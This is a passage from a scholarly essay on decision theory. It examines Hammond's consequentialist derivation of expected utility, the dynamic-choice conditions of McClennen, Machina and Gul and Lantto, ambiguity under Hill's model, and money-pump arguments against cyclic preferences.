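For the common preference for gambles 1 and 3, A would have to be the only acceptable choice with one urn and B the only acceptable choice with the other. The theorem does not favour any row of the table, so an agent may be as cautious as it likes as long as it is equally cautious with both urns.

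Someone with the common preferences might reply that winning nothing is worse after passing up a sure million. Hammond's framework can accommodate this by treating "nothing, with regret" as a separate outcome. The two pairs of gambles then no longer share A and B, so the argument above does not apply. But because the domain is unrestricted, the rule must also cover trees in which "nothing, with regret" appears even though the agent never had a sure million to pass up. It is hard to know how to rank such an outcome.

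### Why the agent must have a ranking

Independence is usually a condition on an existing ranking of prospects. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, present the argument this way, assuming that the agent already maximizes some ranking. Hammond derives the ranking as well as independence.

Completeness follows from non-emptiness. For any A and B, there is a tree in which the agent chooses between them. At least one must be acceptable, so A ≽ B or B ≽ A.

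Transitivity requires a tree with two choices in a row. Take a finite set of prospects and pick two of its members, X and Y. At the start, the agent can take any of the other prospects outright or move on to a node *n*, where it chooses between X and Y. Consequentialism and consistency imply two things about this tree:

- If X is acceptable from the whole set, then X ≽ Y. The agent can reach X only through *n*, so X must be acceptable there.
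- If X is acceptable from the whole set and Y ≽ X, then Y is acceptable from the whole set too. Moving on to *n* is acceptable because it can lead to X, and once there the agent may take Y.

Now suppose A ≽ B and B ≽ C, and let the agent choose from all three. At least one is acceptable. If C is acceptable, so is B, and if B is, so is A. A is therefore acceptable, so A ≽ C.

Someone who prefers a first job to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first cannot meet these conditions. Suppose the first job is acceptable when all three are available. In a decision tree that leaves the choice between the first and third jobs until later, this person would choose the third at that point, so could never end up with the first. The same reasoning rules out the other two jobs, so none of the three is acceptable.

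Hammond had proved a version of this without risk in 1977. According to his abstract in the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, an individual's choices of a single policy for all time can be expanded into consistent dynamic choices, whatever the structure of the problem, if and only if they correspond to an ordering. The proof of transitivity uses a tree in which a choice follows another choice, and the proof of independence uses one in which a choice follows a chance event. Cubitt's *Rational Dynamic Choice and Expected Utility Theory* (1996) showed that different requirements on dynamic choice support the two principles. Hammond and Zank's *Rationality and Dynamic Consistency under Risk and Uncertainty* (2013) derives such requirements, including dynamic consistency and separability, from one consequentialist hypothesis applied to whole trees and their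 subtrees.

Commenting on Grilo's summary of Hammond's 1988 paper, Anthony DiGiovanni objected that the completeness result shows only that we can represent an agent's behaviour by a complete ranking, not that the agent should have one in mind when it deliberates. If two options are both acceptable, they are equally good in that ranking, but an agent that cannot compare them and picks arbitrarily would behave the same way.

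Transitivity does, however, rule out the insensitivity to small improvements that usually distinguishes incomparability from indifference. Suppose someone has no view on whether teaching two people to read is better than helping two people reach sixty, and so finds either acceptable. They would probably still find either acceptable if the reading lessons came with a free book. But if long life is interchangeable with lessons alone and also with lessons plus a book, transitivity makes the lessons as good without the book as with it. In a suitable tree, this person could acceptably end up with the lessons alone when the book was also available. So the theorem allows an agent to feel unable to compare two options, but only if its choices are as sensitive to small improvements as those of an agent that finds them equally good.

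### What continuity adds

These premises imply only an ordering that satisfies independence. Conversely, an agent with any such ordering can meet Hammond's conditions by accepting, at each node, every move that keeps a top-ranked achievable prospect available.

But such an ordering need not fit expected utility. Hammond's example has three outcomes and an agent that maximizes the probability of one, using the probability of another only to break ties. A patient might rank treatments this way, first by the chance of a cure and then by the chance of pain relief. Independence holds, because mixing both treatments with the same third prospect shrinks every difference in probability by the same factor. Yet any chance of a cure, however small, outweighs certain relief, so no finite utilities can fit this patient's choices.

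Hammond excludes such cases with a continuity condition on behaviour. The condition applies to a sequence of trees that differ only in the probabilities at their chance nodes, where these probabilities approach positive limits. If a move is acceptable in every tree from some point in the sequence onward, it must also be acceptable in the tree with the limiting probabilities.

The patient violates this condition. Suppose one treatment cures with probability 1/2 + 1/*m* and otherwise does nothing, while a second cures with probability 1/2 and otherwise relieves pain. However large *m* is, the patient accepts only the first, because it has the better chance of a cure. In the limit, both treatments cure with probability 1/2, and the patient accepts only the second, because it relieves pain when it doesn't cure.

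With continuity in place, expected utility follows by a standard argument. Like Bangkok in the traveller's example, each outcome *y* is exactly as good as some mixture of the best and worst outcomes. Let *v*(*y*) be the probability of the best outcome in that mixture. Independence allows us to replace each outcome in a prospect with its equivalent mixture. A prospect that gives *y* with probability *P*(*y*) is then as good as a chance of the best outcome equal to

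the sum over *y* of *P*(*y*)*v*(*y*).

The agent prefers a larger chance of the best outcome, so it ranks prospects by this sum, which is their expected utility with *v* as the utility function.

### Branches with probability zero

Hammond requires every branch at a chance node to have a positive probability, so his domain is not quite unrestricted. Suppose a choice between A and B lay on a branch with probability zero, and the agent would otherwise get C. The plan to take A and the plan to take B would yield the same prospect, C for certain. If an agent that judges plans by their prospects accepts both, consistency requires it to accept both A and B in a straight choice. Since A and B could be anything, the agent would have to be indifferent between all prospects.

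Removing zero-probability branches from a decision tree matters little when there is only one decision maker. Game theorists need those branches because they test whether a set of strategies is an equilibrium by asking how the other players would respond to a deviation, which has probability zero if everyone follows those strategies. Hammond's *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* therefore allows infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. It adds a refinement axiom, which says that infinitesimal changes in probability may narrow the set of acceptable moves but never add to it. Together with continuity, this leads to a modified rule in which the agent compares ordinary expected utilities and breaks ties using the infinitesimal probabilities and the same utility function.

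### When nobody supplies the probabilities

The 1988 theorem also covers uncertainty without given probabilities, such as uncertainty about which horse will win a race. Some nodes then reveal facts about the state of the world. Once an agent learns that the winner is one of two horses, only those two states remain possible in the trees it faces. The arguments above apply separately to each such event and yield a ranking of prospects for each, and continuity gives each ranking an expected utility form. A version of Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle connects the rankings. If two options have the same results unless a certain event occurs, the agent must rank them as it would after learning that the event had occurred.

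This does not yet determine how likely the agent thinks each horse is to win. An agent that stakes a lot on one horse may think the horse will probably win, or it may value money more if that horse wins. Doubling the horse's probability relative to the others and halving the utility differences in the state where it wins would leave every choice the same.

Hammond separates probability from utility by adding state-independence, which requires that the state of the world not affect the agent's choice if it does not affect what the agent receives. He also assumes that the same outcomes are possible in every state and that the agent does not rank them all equally. The version in Grilo's summary requires at least three options that the agent ranks differently. With these assumptions, the same utility function applies in every state, and the remaining weights are subjective probabilities.

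Bayes' rule follows because the sure-thing principle keeps the relative probabilities of the remaining states fixed. If an agent gives three horses probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and learns that the third has lost, the probabilities of the first two must stay in the ratio of two to one, so they become 2/3 and 1/3.

The assumption that the same outcomes are possible in every state is implausible when one of the states is the agent's death. Hammond relaxed it in later work, allowing different states to have different possible outcomes, provided that a single ranking of the outcomes from all states determines the ranking within each state.

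### Other routes to independence

Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *Atemporal dynamic consistency and expected utility theory*, proved a similar result, that an agent can combine dynamic consistency, separability and the reduction of two-stage lotteries to single-stage ones only if it maximizes expected utility. They state separately the requirements that Hammond's consequentialism combines, which makes it easier to see what an agent could give up.

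One way out is to stop treating two-stage lotteries as equivalent to single ones, as Uzi Segal proposed in 1990. Sarin and Wakker, in *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis*, showed that this isn't enough. They assume that the agent solves trees by folding back, replacing each later node with a sure amount that the agent finds equally good. They also assume that the order of two consecutive chance events doesn't matter if no decision comes between them.

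Their example is an ice-cream vendor whose profit depends on the weather, warm or cold, and on the crowd, big or small. An analyst can draw the decision tree with the weather resolved first, the crowd resolved first, or all four combinations resolved at once. If the vendor folds back the weather-first tree, preferences about what happens on warm days cannot depend on profits on cold days. Likewise, if the vendor folds back the crowd-first tree, preferences about what happens with big crowds cannot depend on profits with small ones. If the three trees are equivalent, both restrictions hold. W. M. Gorman's 1968 theorem then implies that preferences about any set of combinations are independent of profits in the others, which is the independence axiom stated without probabilities.

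The order can matter to an agent that folds back, such as the risk-weighted agent with *r*(*p*) = *p*². Suppose that warm and cold weather are equally likely, that big and small crowds are equally likely, and that the weather and the crowd size are independent. The vendor hires a helper when the crowd is big, and so earns a profit with a utility of 8 on a warm day and 0 on a cold one. With a small crowd, the vendor works alone and gets a utility of 4 in any weather.

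| | Values at the later nodes | Value of the whole tree |
|---|---|---|
| Weather first | Warm 5, cold 1 | 2 |
| Crowd first | Big 2, small 4 | 2.5 |
| All combinations at once | none | 2.5 |

An expected utility maximizer values all three trees at 4. If the risk-weighted vendor could stay at home for a utility of 2.2, the vendor's choice about going to work would depend on which event the analyst drew first. Sarin and Wakker accept that the order of events may influence people in psychological experiments, but in decision analysis they regard it as an arbitrary feature of the diagram.

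Their argument requires far less than Hammond's, since it works within one small tree and the probabilities may be unknown. Its conclusion is also weaker, because this form of independence allows utilities to differ from state to state. The argument applies only to agents that fold back. Machina's and McClennen's agents do not fold back in this way, because the value of a later node can depend on what could have happened elsewhere in the tree. They can still treat the vendor's three trees as equivalent.

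Gul and Lantto looked for a condition on later choices that even someone who rejects separability could accept. They start with an agent whose ranking is continuous and always favours better odds. Their condition, which they call weak consequentialism, applies when the agent reaches a later node where it can still get the prospect that its best plan promised, and where everything else available was also available at the start. Taking that prospect must then still be acceptable. An agent in this position has nothing to be disappointed or elated about, so it has no obvious reason to change its mind.

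This weaker condition is equivalent to betweenness, which requires an agent that is indifferent between two prospects to be indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. Betweenness is weaker than independence and permits many of the choices that conflict with expected utility, but it still rules out the preferences of the risk-weighted agent in the urn example. That agent is indifferent between a sure utility of 1 and an even chance of 4 or nothing, yet it values an even mixture of the two at only 0.75. A defender of risk-weighted utility must therefore reject weak consequentialism as well as full separability.

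### Prerationality

In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, Hammond (2022) starts from the agent's preferences instead of its behaviour. He supposes that, for each event and any two prospects, the agent has a view on which prospect it would regret choosing, if either. These views are prerational if some behaviour rule, defined for every finite tree, leads at every node to exactly those achievable prospects that the agent would not regret choosing. Hammond proves that the views are prerational if and only if those for each event form a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence, and a strict form of the sure-thing principle connects the rankings for different events. With continuity and the assumptions about states described above, a prerational agent must maximize subjective expected utility and give every state a positive probability.

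Hammond uses "regrettable" to describe a mistake that the agent could have recognized beforehand, not a reasonable bet that loses or the unpleasant feeling of having lost. He borrows an example that Savage used to explain why he had come to see his own Allais preferences as an error. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to have a radio installed for $93.85 more, which seems trivial next to the price of the car. Then he realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never pay that much for a radio.

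Raiffa's urn with no prize for an orange ball creates a similar problem for an agent that prefers gamble 3 to gamble 4 but A to B. If the agent takes A after a white ball, it ends up with gamble 4, which is regrettable given its preference at 8:55 for gamble 3. If it takes B, its choice is regrettable given its preference at 9:05 for A. No behaviour rule avoids both regrets, so the agent's preferences are not prerational.

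The car buyer recognizes his mistake once he considers the radio separately, but it is less clear that taking B as planned is a similar mistake. Hammond counts it as one because he judges each choice against what the agent can still achieve. His agent forms a fresh plan at every node, and only the first move of each plan counts as behaviour. Hammond accepts that the agent's plans will typically be dynamically inconsistent but regards this as irrelevant, because actual behaviour is consistent by construction. This definition of behaviour excludes resolute agents, who act on their original plans. The restatement explains more clearly what is supposed to be wrong with Allais preferences, but it still depends on the assumption about later choices that McClennen rejects.

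### Trees too large to analyse

The theorem requires a behaviour rule for every finite tree, but no real agent can analyse all of them. Even in chess, which is finite, neither people nor computers can follow most positions to the end of the game. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, considers an agent that must cut off parts of its tree. At each cut, the agent assigns a number estimating how well things will go from there. It then maximizes the expected value of these numbers, much as recent chess programs estimate the value of positions they cannot search fully.

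Hammond describes a cycle that the agent repeats after each decision. The agent discards the branches that are no longer possible, uses the time and effort this frees to build a richer model of what remains, and makes the best choice in that model. For example, an agency deciding whether to deepen a village well begins with the cost of drilling and a new pump, and the effect of more water on local prices. It may then realize that the deeper well could lower the water table under neighbouring villages. It now has to decide whether to pay for a geological survey, which was not in the original tree.

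In an enlivened tree, the agent cannot foresee some of the changes even in outline. An agent whose model omits something important, like a Ulysses who has never heard of the sirens, may choose rationally within the model and still end in disaster.

Such an agent has good reason not to follow its first plan rigidly, because it made the plan using a poorer model. This supports revising plans when an agent learns something it had not considered. It doesn't help Hammond against McClennen in Raiffa's urn, where the agent knows the whole decision tree at 8:55, including exactly what a white ball would mean.

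## Which premise can a non-maximizer reject?

Hammond's premises apply to whole trees, which makes it hard to see what an agent with Allais preferences must give up. McClennen therefore split Hammond's consequentialism into separate conditions on sequential choice and showed that they imply ordering and independence. Lotito states these conditions formally, and four of them are enough to derive independence.

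### The argument in four conditions

- Reduction: if the agent makes one choice at the start and chance does the rest, it judges each plan by its prospect and nothing else.
- Agreement between planning and step-by-step choice: the agent accepts a plan exactly when it would accept it if a single choice at the start settled every later move, as though a machine then carried out the plan.
- Dynamic consistency: at a later node, the agent accepts exactly those options that continue a plan it accepted at the start. The condition applies only if some accepted plan can still reach that node.
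- Separability: at a later node, the agent accepts exactly those options that it would accept if the tree began there.

Suppose an agent faces a tree that leads with probability *p* to a choice between A and B, and otherwise to C. Reduction and agreement imply that the agent accepts the plan to take A exactly when it accepts A*p*C in a straight choice between A*p*C and B*p*C. By dynamic consistency, it accepts A at the later node exactly when it accepted that plan. By separability, it accepts A at that node exactly when it accepts A in a straight choice between A and B. The agent therefore accepts A over B exactly when it accepts A*p*C over B*p*C, which is the independence condition.

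At the later node, dynamic consistency requires the agent to choose as it planned, and the plan may depend on C. Separability requires it to choose as it would if the tree began at that node, so C can't affect the choice. If the agent's preferences violate independence, then in some trees no choice meets both requirements.

McClennen's illustration uses preferences that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979. An agent prefers $2,400 for sure to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. It would still prefer the 33% chance if the other gamble were slightly better, paying $2,401 with probability 34% and otherwise $1. At the start, the agent can take this improved gamble or enter a lottery that pays nothing with probability 66% and, with probability 34%, lets the agent choose between $2,400 and the 33/34 chance of $2,500.

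| Agent | Reduction | Agreement | Dynamic consistency | Separability | Prospect it ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | keeps | keeps | drops | keeps | 34% chance of $2,400 |
| Sophisticated | keeps | drops | keeps | keeps | 34% chance of $2,401, otherwise $1 |
| Resolute | keeps | keeps | keeps | drops | 33% chance of $2,500 |
| Non-reducing | drops | keeps | keeps | keeps | 34% chance of $2,401, otherwise $1 |

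The naive agent enters the lottery planning to gamble on $2,500, but takes the $2,400 if it gets the choice, so it ends up with a prospect worse in every respect than the improved gamble it turned down at the start. The sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the improved gamble. It would enter the lottery if a machine could carry out the plan to gamble on $2,500, so it judges the same plan differently depending on who executes it. The resolute agent enters the lottery and gambles on $2,500 when its turn comes, although it would take the $2,400 if it were offered the same choice with no lottery beforehand.

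Each of these agents satisfies three of the conditions and still violates independence, so no three of them are enough for the derivation.

Writers classify the sophisticated agent differently. McClennen credits it with dynamic consistency because it never adopts a plan that it will abandon. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, says that it may violate dynamic consistency. Her test compares an agent's behaviour in a tree with what it would choose if it had to settle everything at the start, and so combines two of McClennen's conditions. Lotito, discussing Machina, says that the sophisticated agent violates reduction. All three descriptions fit the same behaviour, so calling sophisticated choice "consistent" is not enough to defend it.

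### Dropping reduction

The non-reducing agent is the least familiar of the four. Uzi Segal proposed it in 1990, and the risk-weighted agent with *r*(*p*) = *p*² shows how it works. In Raiffa's urn with $1 million for an orange ball, the agent works back from the end of the tree and values the plan to take B at 1.0029 and the plan to take A at 1. It therefore plans to take B and does so, with no conflict between 8:55 and 9:05. But if someone offers it the same chances in a single draw of 100 tickets, it values them at 0.9851 and prefers the sure million.

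An agent that accepts reduction has to regard one of these two values as a mistake, but an agent that rejects reduction can say that a two-stage lottery differs from a one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities.

Rejecting reduction seems reasonable in some cases. A patient who waits a week for each of two test results may care how many stages there are, because the waiting is unpleasant. But both stages of Raiffa's urn could be over in ten minutes, and an agent that feels no suspense has no obvious reason to count them. If it counts them anyway, it also faces the ice-cream vendor's difficulty, since its decision to go to work may depend on whether the diagram puts the weather or the size of the crowd first. Etchart-Vincent reports that people often violate reduction in experiments, and suggests that few theorists have pursued Segal's proposal because it makes probabilities in decision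 trees awkward to handle.

### Risk that the agent has already borne

Machina gives up separability, as McClennen does, but he starts from the form of the agent's preferences. Expected utility adds up the branches separately, so ruling one out never changes the ranking of the plans. If preferences are not additive across branches, what one branch contributes depends on what the others offer, so ruling one out can reverse the ranking, as it does in the urn example.

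Machina concludes that such an agent shouldn't cut the branch off. He writes that a risk the agent ran but that didn't come about is gone "in the sense of having been consumed", and it may still affect what the agent wants next. At a later node, the agent applies its original ranking to complete prospects, including the branches that chance has already ruled out. So after a white ball is drawn, the risk-weighted agent still compares gamble 1 with gamble 2, rather than A alone with B alone, and takes A as planned.

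Machina's best-known example is about a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them outright. This violates independence, which requires someone indifferent between two outcomes to be indifferent between either outcome and any mixture of the two. They agree that Abigail gets the treat on heads, and the coin lands heads. Benjamin then asks for another toss. He can point out that his mother has just said she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat outright, and that she now faces that same choice.

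If the mother accepted separability, she would have to agree to another toss after this one and after every later one, and nobody would ever get the treat. In Machina's example, she answers that Benjamin has had his chance. She judges the choice from the start, when she wanted an even lottery between the children. Giving Abigail the treat now completes that lottery, while another toss after heads would give Benjamin a 75% chance overall.

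Most people side with the mother, but the example relies on fairness. One could restore independence by treating "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" as a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother chose her". Gul and Lantto set the example aside for a similar reason. They think it depends on equity, which matters here because the treat can't be divided, and that it may have little to do with rational choice under uncertainty.

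Machina also gives examples, about eating pizza and watching films, in which what someone wants next depends on what they have already had. But a person who has eaten three slices is full, whereas the chance of drawing an orange ball had no such effect on the agent who drew a white one. If running the risk left the agent anxious or disappointed, we can include that in the outcomes. If it had no lasting effect, Machina's opponents will ask why it should still count. He has to reply that the agent always cared about its overall spread of chances, and that the draw gives it no reason to care about something else instead. This reply is coherent, but it will persuade only someone who already thinks it reasonable to care about the overall spread.

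Etchart-Vincent distinguishes Machina's approach from McClennen's. Machina's agent still prefers A when it holds a white ball, so it needs no willpower to choose A. In more general cases, she argues, keeping to a plan takes effort, and a defender of resolute choice has to explain why an agent would make that effort.

### A condition between the two

If past risks matter only because they please or disappoint the agent, they should stop mattering when nothing has been gained or lost. Gul and Lantto based weak consequentialism on this idea. It says that if an agent can still get what it would get under its best plan, and has gained no new options, it may choose that.

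The condition is stronger than it may seem. Suppose an agent is indifferent between two prospects, X and Y, but would rather have either one outright than a mixture of the two. It can take X, or accept a lottery that either gives it Y or lets it choose between X and Y. Both X and Y are among its best prospects at the start, since it can be sure of getting Y by accepting the lottery and choosing Y if it gets the choice. If it does get the choice, weak consequentialism makes X acceptable. But accepting the lottery with a plan to choose X yields a mixture of X and Y, so the mixture must be as good as either of them, contrary to the agent's preference.

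Machina's mother also violates this condition. Her best prospect at the start was an even lottery between the children. After the coin lands heads, she could still have that lottery by tossing again, but she refuses to.

Gul and Lantto also show that, for an agent that has a continuous ranking and favours better odds, weak consequentialism is equivalent to a condition about planning. Their example is a commuter who finds two plans equally good and better than any other. One is to drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, and the other is to take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. The condition requires that a plan to drive if it rains and walk if it is sunny be just as good. Otherwise, the commuter couldn't decide what to do in the rain without first settling what to do in the sun.

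The risk-weighted agent can be in that position. Suppose a fair coin toss decides which of two rooms it enters, and each room offers the same choice between a sure utility of 1 and an even chance of 4 or 0. The agent values taking the sure thing in both rooms at 1, and it values gambling in both rooms at 1 too. But a plan to gamble in one room and take the sure thing in the other is an even mixture of the two options, and the agent values that mixture at only 0.75.

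An agent that follows Machina's rule therefore can't decide what to do in the first room without considering what it would have done in the second, which it will never enter. This is true even though the second room is no better or worse than the first and disappointment plays no part. Agents that respect betweenness don't have this problem. Gul and Lantto show that such an agent behaves as an expected utility maximizer within any one decision tree, although its utility function may differ between trees.

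### Is this sunk-cost reasoning?

Much of the recent debate is about ambiguity, where the agent doesn't know the probabilities. Theorists there face the same dilemma. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020) lists Peter Klibanoff and Eran Hanany among those who follow Machina in giving up separability, and Edi Karni, Zvi Safra and Marciano Siniscalchi among those who keep separability and give up dynamic consistency.

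Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, think both responses lead to absurd behaviour. They argue that theories that treat ambiguity aversion as rational allow irrelevant sunk costs to sway agents, or allow agents to avoid information, and that most economists would call either irrational.

The charge that matters for an agent that drops separability is that it commits the sunk cost fallacy. The usual example is someone who drives through a storm to a concert because the ticket cost $100, but would have stayed at home if the ticket had been a gift. Machina's rule doesn't recommend this. The money is gone whether the person goes or stays, and someone who had considered the possibility of a storm in advance, and cared only about the final outcomes, would have planned to stay at home. History affects Machina's agent only through the prospects the agent could have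 had from the start, so it doesn't have to treat every past expense as a reason.

But history does affect the agent in ways that look very similar. Suppose two neighbours have the same savings and the same risk-weighted preferences. Each holds a white ball, has received nothing from the draw, and can now choose between A and B. An orange ball would have paid the first neighbour $1 million and the second nothing. The first takes A, worth 1 on its own, and the second takes B, worth 1.24. If the first neighbour forgot what an orange ball would have paid, she could not work out what to do.

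In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi defends the theories by arguing that the behaviour Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to results from basic trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. He argues that an agent who turns down information is weighing the value of that information against the value of commitment. The sophisticated agent at the urn makes a similar trade-off under risk when it refuses to look at the ball, because ignorance keeps it to its plan.

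This is a good defence of agents that keep separability, whose choices at a later node never depend on what might have happened. It doesn't help the neighbour who missed the million. She has all the information she needs and can commit herself, and the complaint is about what she commits to. The two rooms make the complaint harder to answer, because the agent's choice there depends on what it would have done in a situation that never arose, which goes beyond ordinary sunk costs. A defender can say that the agent only has to pick a plan and remember it. But someone who hasn't accepted that plans are binding will see no reason why one room should matter to what the agent does in the other.

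### Giving up ordering instead

All these agents keep a complete ranking of prospects and give up independence. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1988 that it is safer to keep independence and give up the complete ranking. Etchart-Vincent describes the exchange that followed as a dispute over whether sophisticated agents violate important principles of coherence.

The principle at stake is that if the agent is indifferent between two options at a later node, substituting one for the other should not change which plans it accepts at the start. A sophisticated agent that violates independence will violate this principle in some cases. Suppose the risk-weighted agent can sign for A at 8:55 free of charge, or can wait and take B after a white ball. Waiting is worth 0.9851, so it signs. Now replace B with a sure sum that the agent values at 1.24, the same as B. At 9:05 it would be indifferent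 to this change, but at 8:55 waiting is now worth 1.0029, so it no longer signs.

Seidenfeld's alternative draws on the work of Isaac Levi. It involves an agent that has several utility functions and has not settled on one. The agent accepts an option if at least one of the functions ranks it highest. It often cannot compare two options, but it is indifferent between them only if every function gives them equal expected utility. Swapping two options it is indifferent between does not change any plan's value under any of the functions, so the agent passes the test.

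Hammond replied by defending ordering. His theorem derives both ordering and independence, so he has no reason to regard either as safer to give up. Seidenfeld's agent passes the substitution test but fails Hammond's consequentialism in other trees, such as those where someone who can't compare reading lessons with long life ends up without the free book.

McClennen replied that agents who give up independence don't have to be sophisticated. A resolute agent judges whole plans, and it never assumes that two prizes of equal value on their own are interchangeable as parts of a plan. Włodek Rabinowicz also defended sophisticated agents, by rejecting the principle of substitution. He argued that an agent that cares about its overall spread of chances can be indifferent between two options at 9:05 and still have good reason at 8:55 to care which of them it will face. He also proposed a compromise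 he called wise choice, which Etchart-Vincent describes as sophisticated choice without separability. A wise agent predicts its later choices but allows that its plan may affect what it prefers when it makes them.

Rabinowicz's reply seems right but limited. For an agent that plans ahead, the principle of substitution comes very close to independence for prospects the agent values equally, so appealing to it can't persuade someone who already doubts independence. Seidenfeld's comparison is more useful for showing what an agent loses by each concession. An agent without a complete ranking may fail to take an available improvement, whereas a sophisticated agent without independence can't simplify its later options before it plans.

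### Whose tree is it?

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that a non-maximizer may not have to reject any premise. His example is an investor in a company testing a new drug. She has solid evidence that the drug has a 1/3 chance of performing at a regular level, but doesn't know how the remaining 2/3 divides between good and bad performance. She can place bets that pay $10 million, and she prefers a bet on "regular" to a bet on "good" because she knows the odds of the first. She also prefers a bet on "good or bad" to a bet on "regular or bad", because she knows the first bet has a 2/3 chance of paying. No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, which follow the same pattern as those in Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example.

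Suppose the company will announce only whether the drug is bad. If it announces that the drug isn't bad, each pair of bets becomes a choice between "regular" and "good". Separability requires her to choose the same way in both, so she must go against one of her original preferences. Hill objects that this assumes she was planning for only those two announcements. She may have thought the company could also say nothing.

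To show that this matters, he gives the investor a range of probabilities and has her value each bet by its lowest chance of winning in that range. After hearing "not bad", she thinks the chance of regular performance is at least 1/3 and the chance of good performance could be zero, so she favours "regular". If she hears nothing, her preferences don't change. Let the chance of silence be 2/3 and the chance of hearing "bad" lie between 1/12 and 1/6. At the start, she then values her bets as follows:

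| Bet | Lowest chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Regular | 5/18, or about 0.28 |
| Good | 0 |
| Regular or bad | 7/18, or about 0.39 |
| Good or bad | 19/36, or about 0.53 |

She has the Ellsberg preferences and is dynamically consistent in Hill's sense. This consistency requires her to prefer one bet to another at the start if she would like it at least as much after every message she expects, and more after some. Between "regular or bad" and "good or bad", she prefers the first if she hears "not bad" and the second if she hears nothing. Because her preference depends on what she hears, consistency allows her to prefer either bet at the start. An expected utility maximizer may likewise prefer one bet now and another after hearing some news.

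Hill then considers an investor who really does expect only "bad" or "not bad". He proves that, if she is consistent, her range of probabilities must combine every probability she allows for each announcement with every probability she allows for the drug's performance after it. Beliefs of this form can't produce the Ellsberg preferences, so Hill concludes that if an investor has those preferences, the theorist has probably drawn the wrong tree.

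This is a fair warning to theorists, who often assume that people plan for the same events as they do. But Hill's solution has a serious drawback for the investor when the tree is right. The chance of regular performance equals the chance of hearing "not bad" multiplied by the chance of regular performance given that message. If either factor can vary independently of the other, so does the product. The investor can therefore keep the 1/3 for which she has solid evidence only by settling on a single probability for everything else, which makes her an expected utility maximizer.

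Hill's own treatment of information shows the difficulty. He supposes that the investor expects to learn whether the drug is regular, and that someone offers to tell her instead whether it is bad. If she declines, a bet on "regular" is worth 1/3. In one of his cases, her probability range for regular performance widens to between 2/15 and 4/5 as soon as she accepts. Even if she can choose between bets on "regular" and "good" after hearing the news, her position is then worth only 2/15, so she declines. Hill regards this as reasonable, since by accepting she would lose information she would otherwise have received. That loss is real, but it is hard to see why it should weaken the evidence she already has about the drug.

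The argument helps even less with known risks. Hill's investor can revise her range of probabilities to suit the tree, but the agent at Raiffa's urn has no range to revise. It knows the whole tree at 8:55, so it can't say it was planning for a different one.

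## Can a resolute agent be money-pumped?

A money pump is a series of offers, known in advance, that leads an agent to pay for what it could have kept for free. The binding order that a sophisticated agent buys at Raiffa's urn is a simple example. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson tries to construct a pump against every violation of expected utility, and he finds one for each axiom except continuity, where he comes close. He thinks preferences are irrational if they would expose an agent to a pump in even one possible situation, however unlikely, because being rational shouldn't depend on luck. But whether a pump works depends on how the agent chooses as well as on what it prefers.

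### Pumps for cyclic preferences

Gustafsson illustrates the standard money pump with a story set in 1955. A professor holds an offer of a full professorship (A) at $5,000. He prefers an assistant professorship (C) at $6,000 to A because it pays a lot more. He prefers an associate professorship (B) at $5,500 to C because it has more prestige and pays only a little less, and he prefers A to B for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract and moves him from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A. The professor ends up with his original contract and $60 less.

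The pump needs only the last of these payments. Let A− be the full professorship less $20. A− is a souring of A, meaning a version that is certain to be slightly worse. The professor prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and he still prefers A− to B and C to A−.

A myopic professor accepts every offer and ends up with A−. A naive professor needs a rule for picking a plan, because whatever he aims for, he prefers something else he could get. Gustafsson suggests a rule that excludes an option if the professor prefers another available option both to it and to everything he ranks below it. This rules out A−, because he prefers A both to A− and to B, the only post he ranks below A−. The rule allows A, B and C, so he may set out to get B and, once he has it, pay to exchange it for A.

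Frederic Schick pointed out in 1986 that an agent can avoid this pump by looking ahead. The professor can predict that if he holds B, he will pay to exchange it for A. Trading C for B would therefore leave him with A−, and he prefers C. So he accepts the first offer, refuses the second and keeps C without paying anything.

McClennen concluded that money pumps work only against short-sighted choosers. Rabinowicz had argued the same, but in 1997 he discovered a pump that works against sophisticated ones, although he still doubted that it showed cyclic preferences to be irrational. In his version, the dean makes three offers and repeats any offer the professor refuses. With one offer left, the professor would accept it, moving from A to C, from C to B or from B to A−. With two left, he would also accept. If he held C, accepting would lead to A− and refusing would lead to B. If he held A, accepting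 would lead to B and refusing would lead to C. So at the start, accepting leads to A− and refusing leads to B. He prefers A− to B, so he accepts all three offers.

This argument assumes that the professor would still choose rationally after refusing the first offer, even though it implies that refusing would be a mistake. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids this assumption by rearranging the offers. In its Upfront Money Pump, the dean first offers to leave the professor alone for $20. If the professor refuses, the dean offers to exchange A for B, and if the professor refuses again, A for C. Accepting any offer ends the negotiation.

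The professor would accept the last offer, because he prefers C to A. He would accept the second, because refusing it would leave him with C and he prefers B. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave him with B, and he prefers A−, so he accepts and pays $20 for the contract he already has. As with the binding order at the urn, the argument requires only that he trust his own rationality as long as he has made no mistake.

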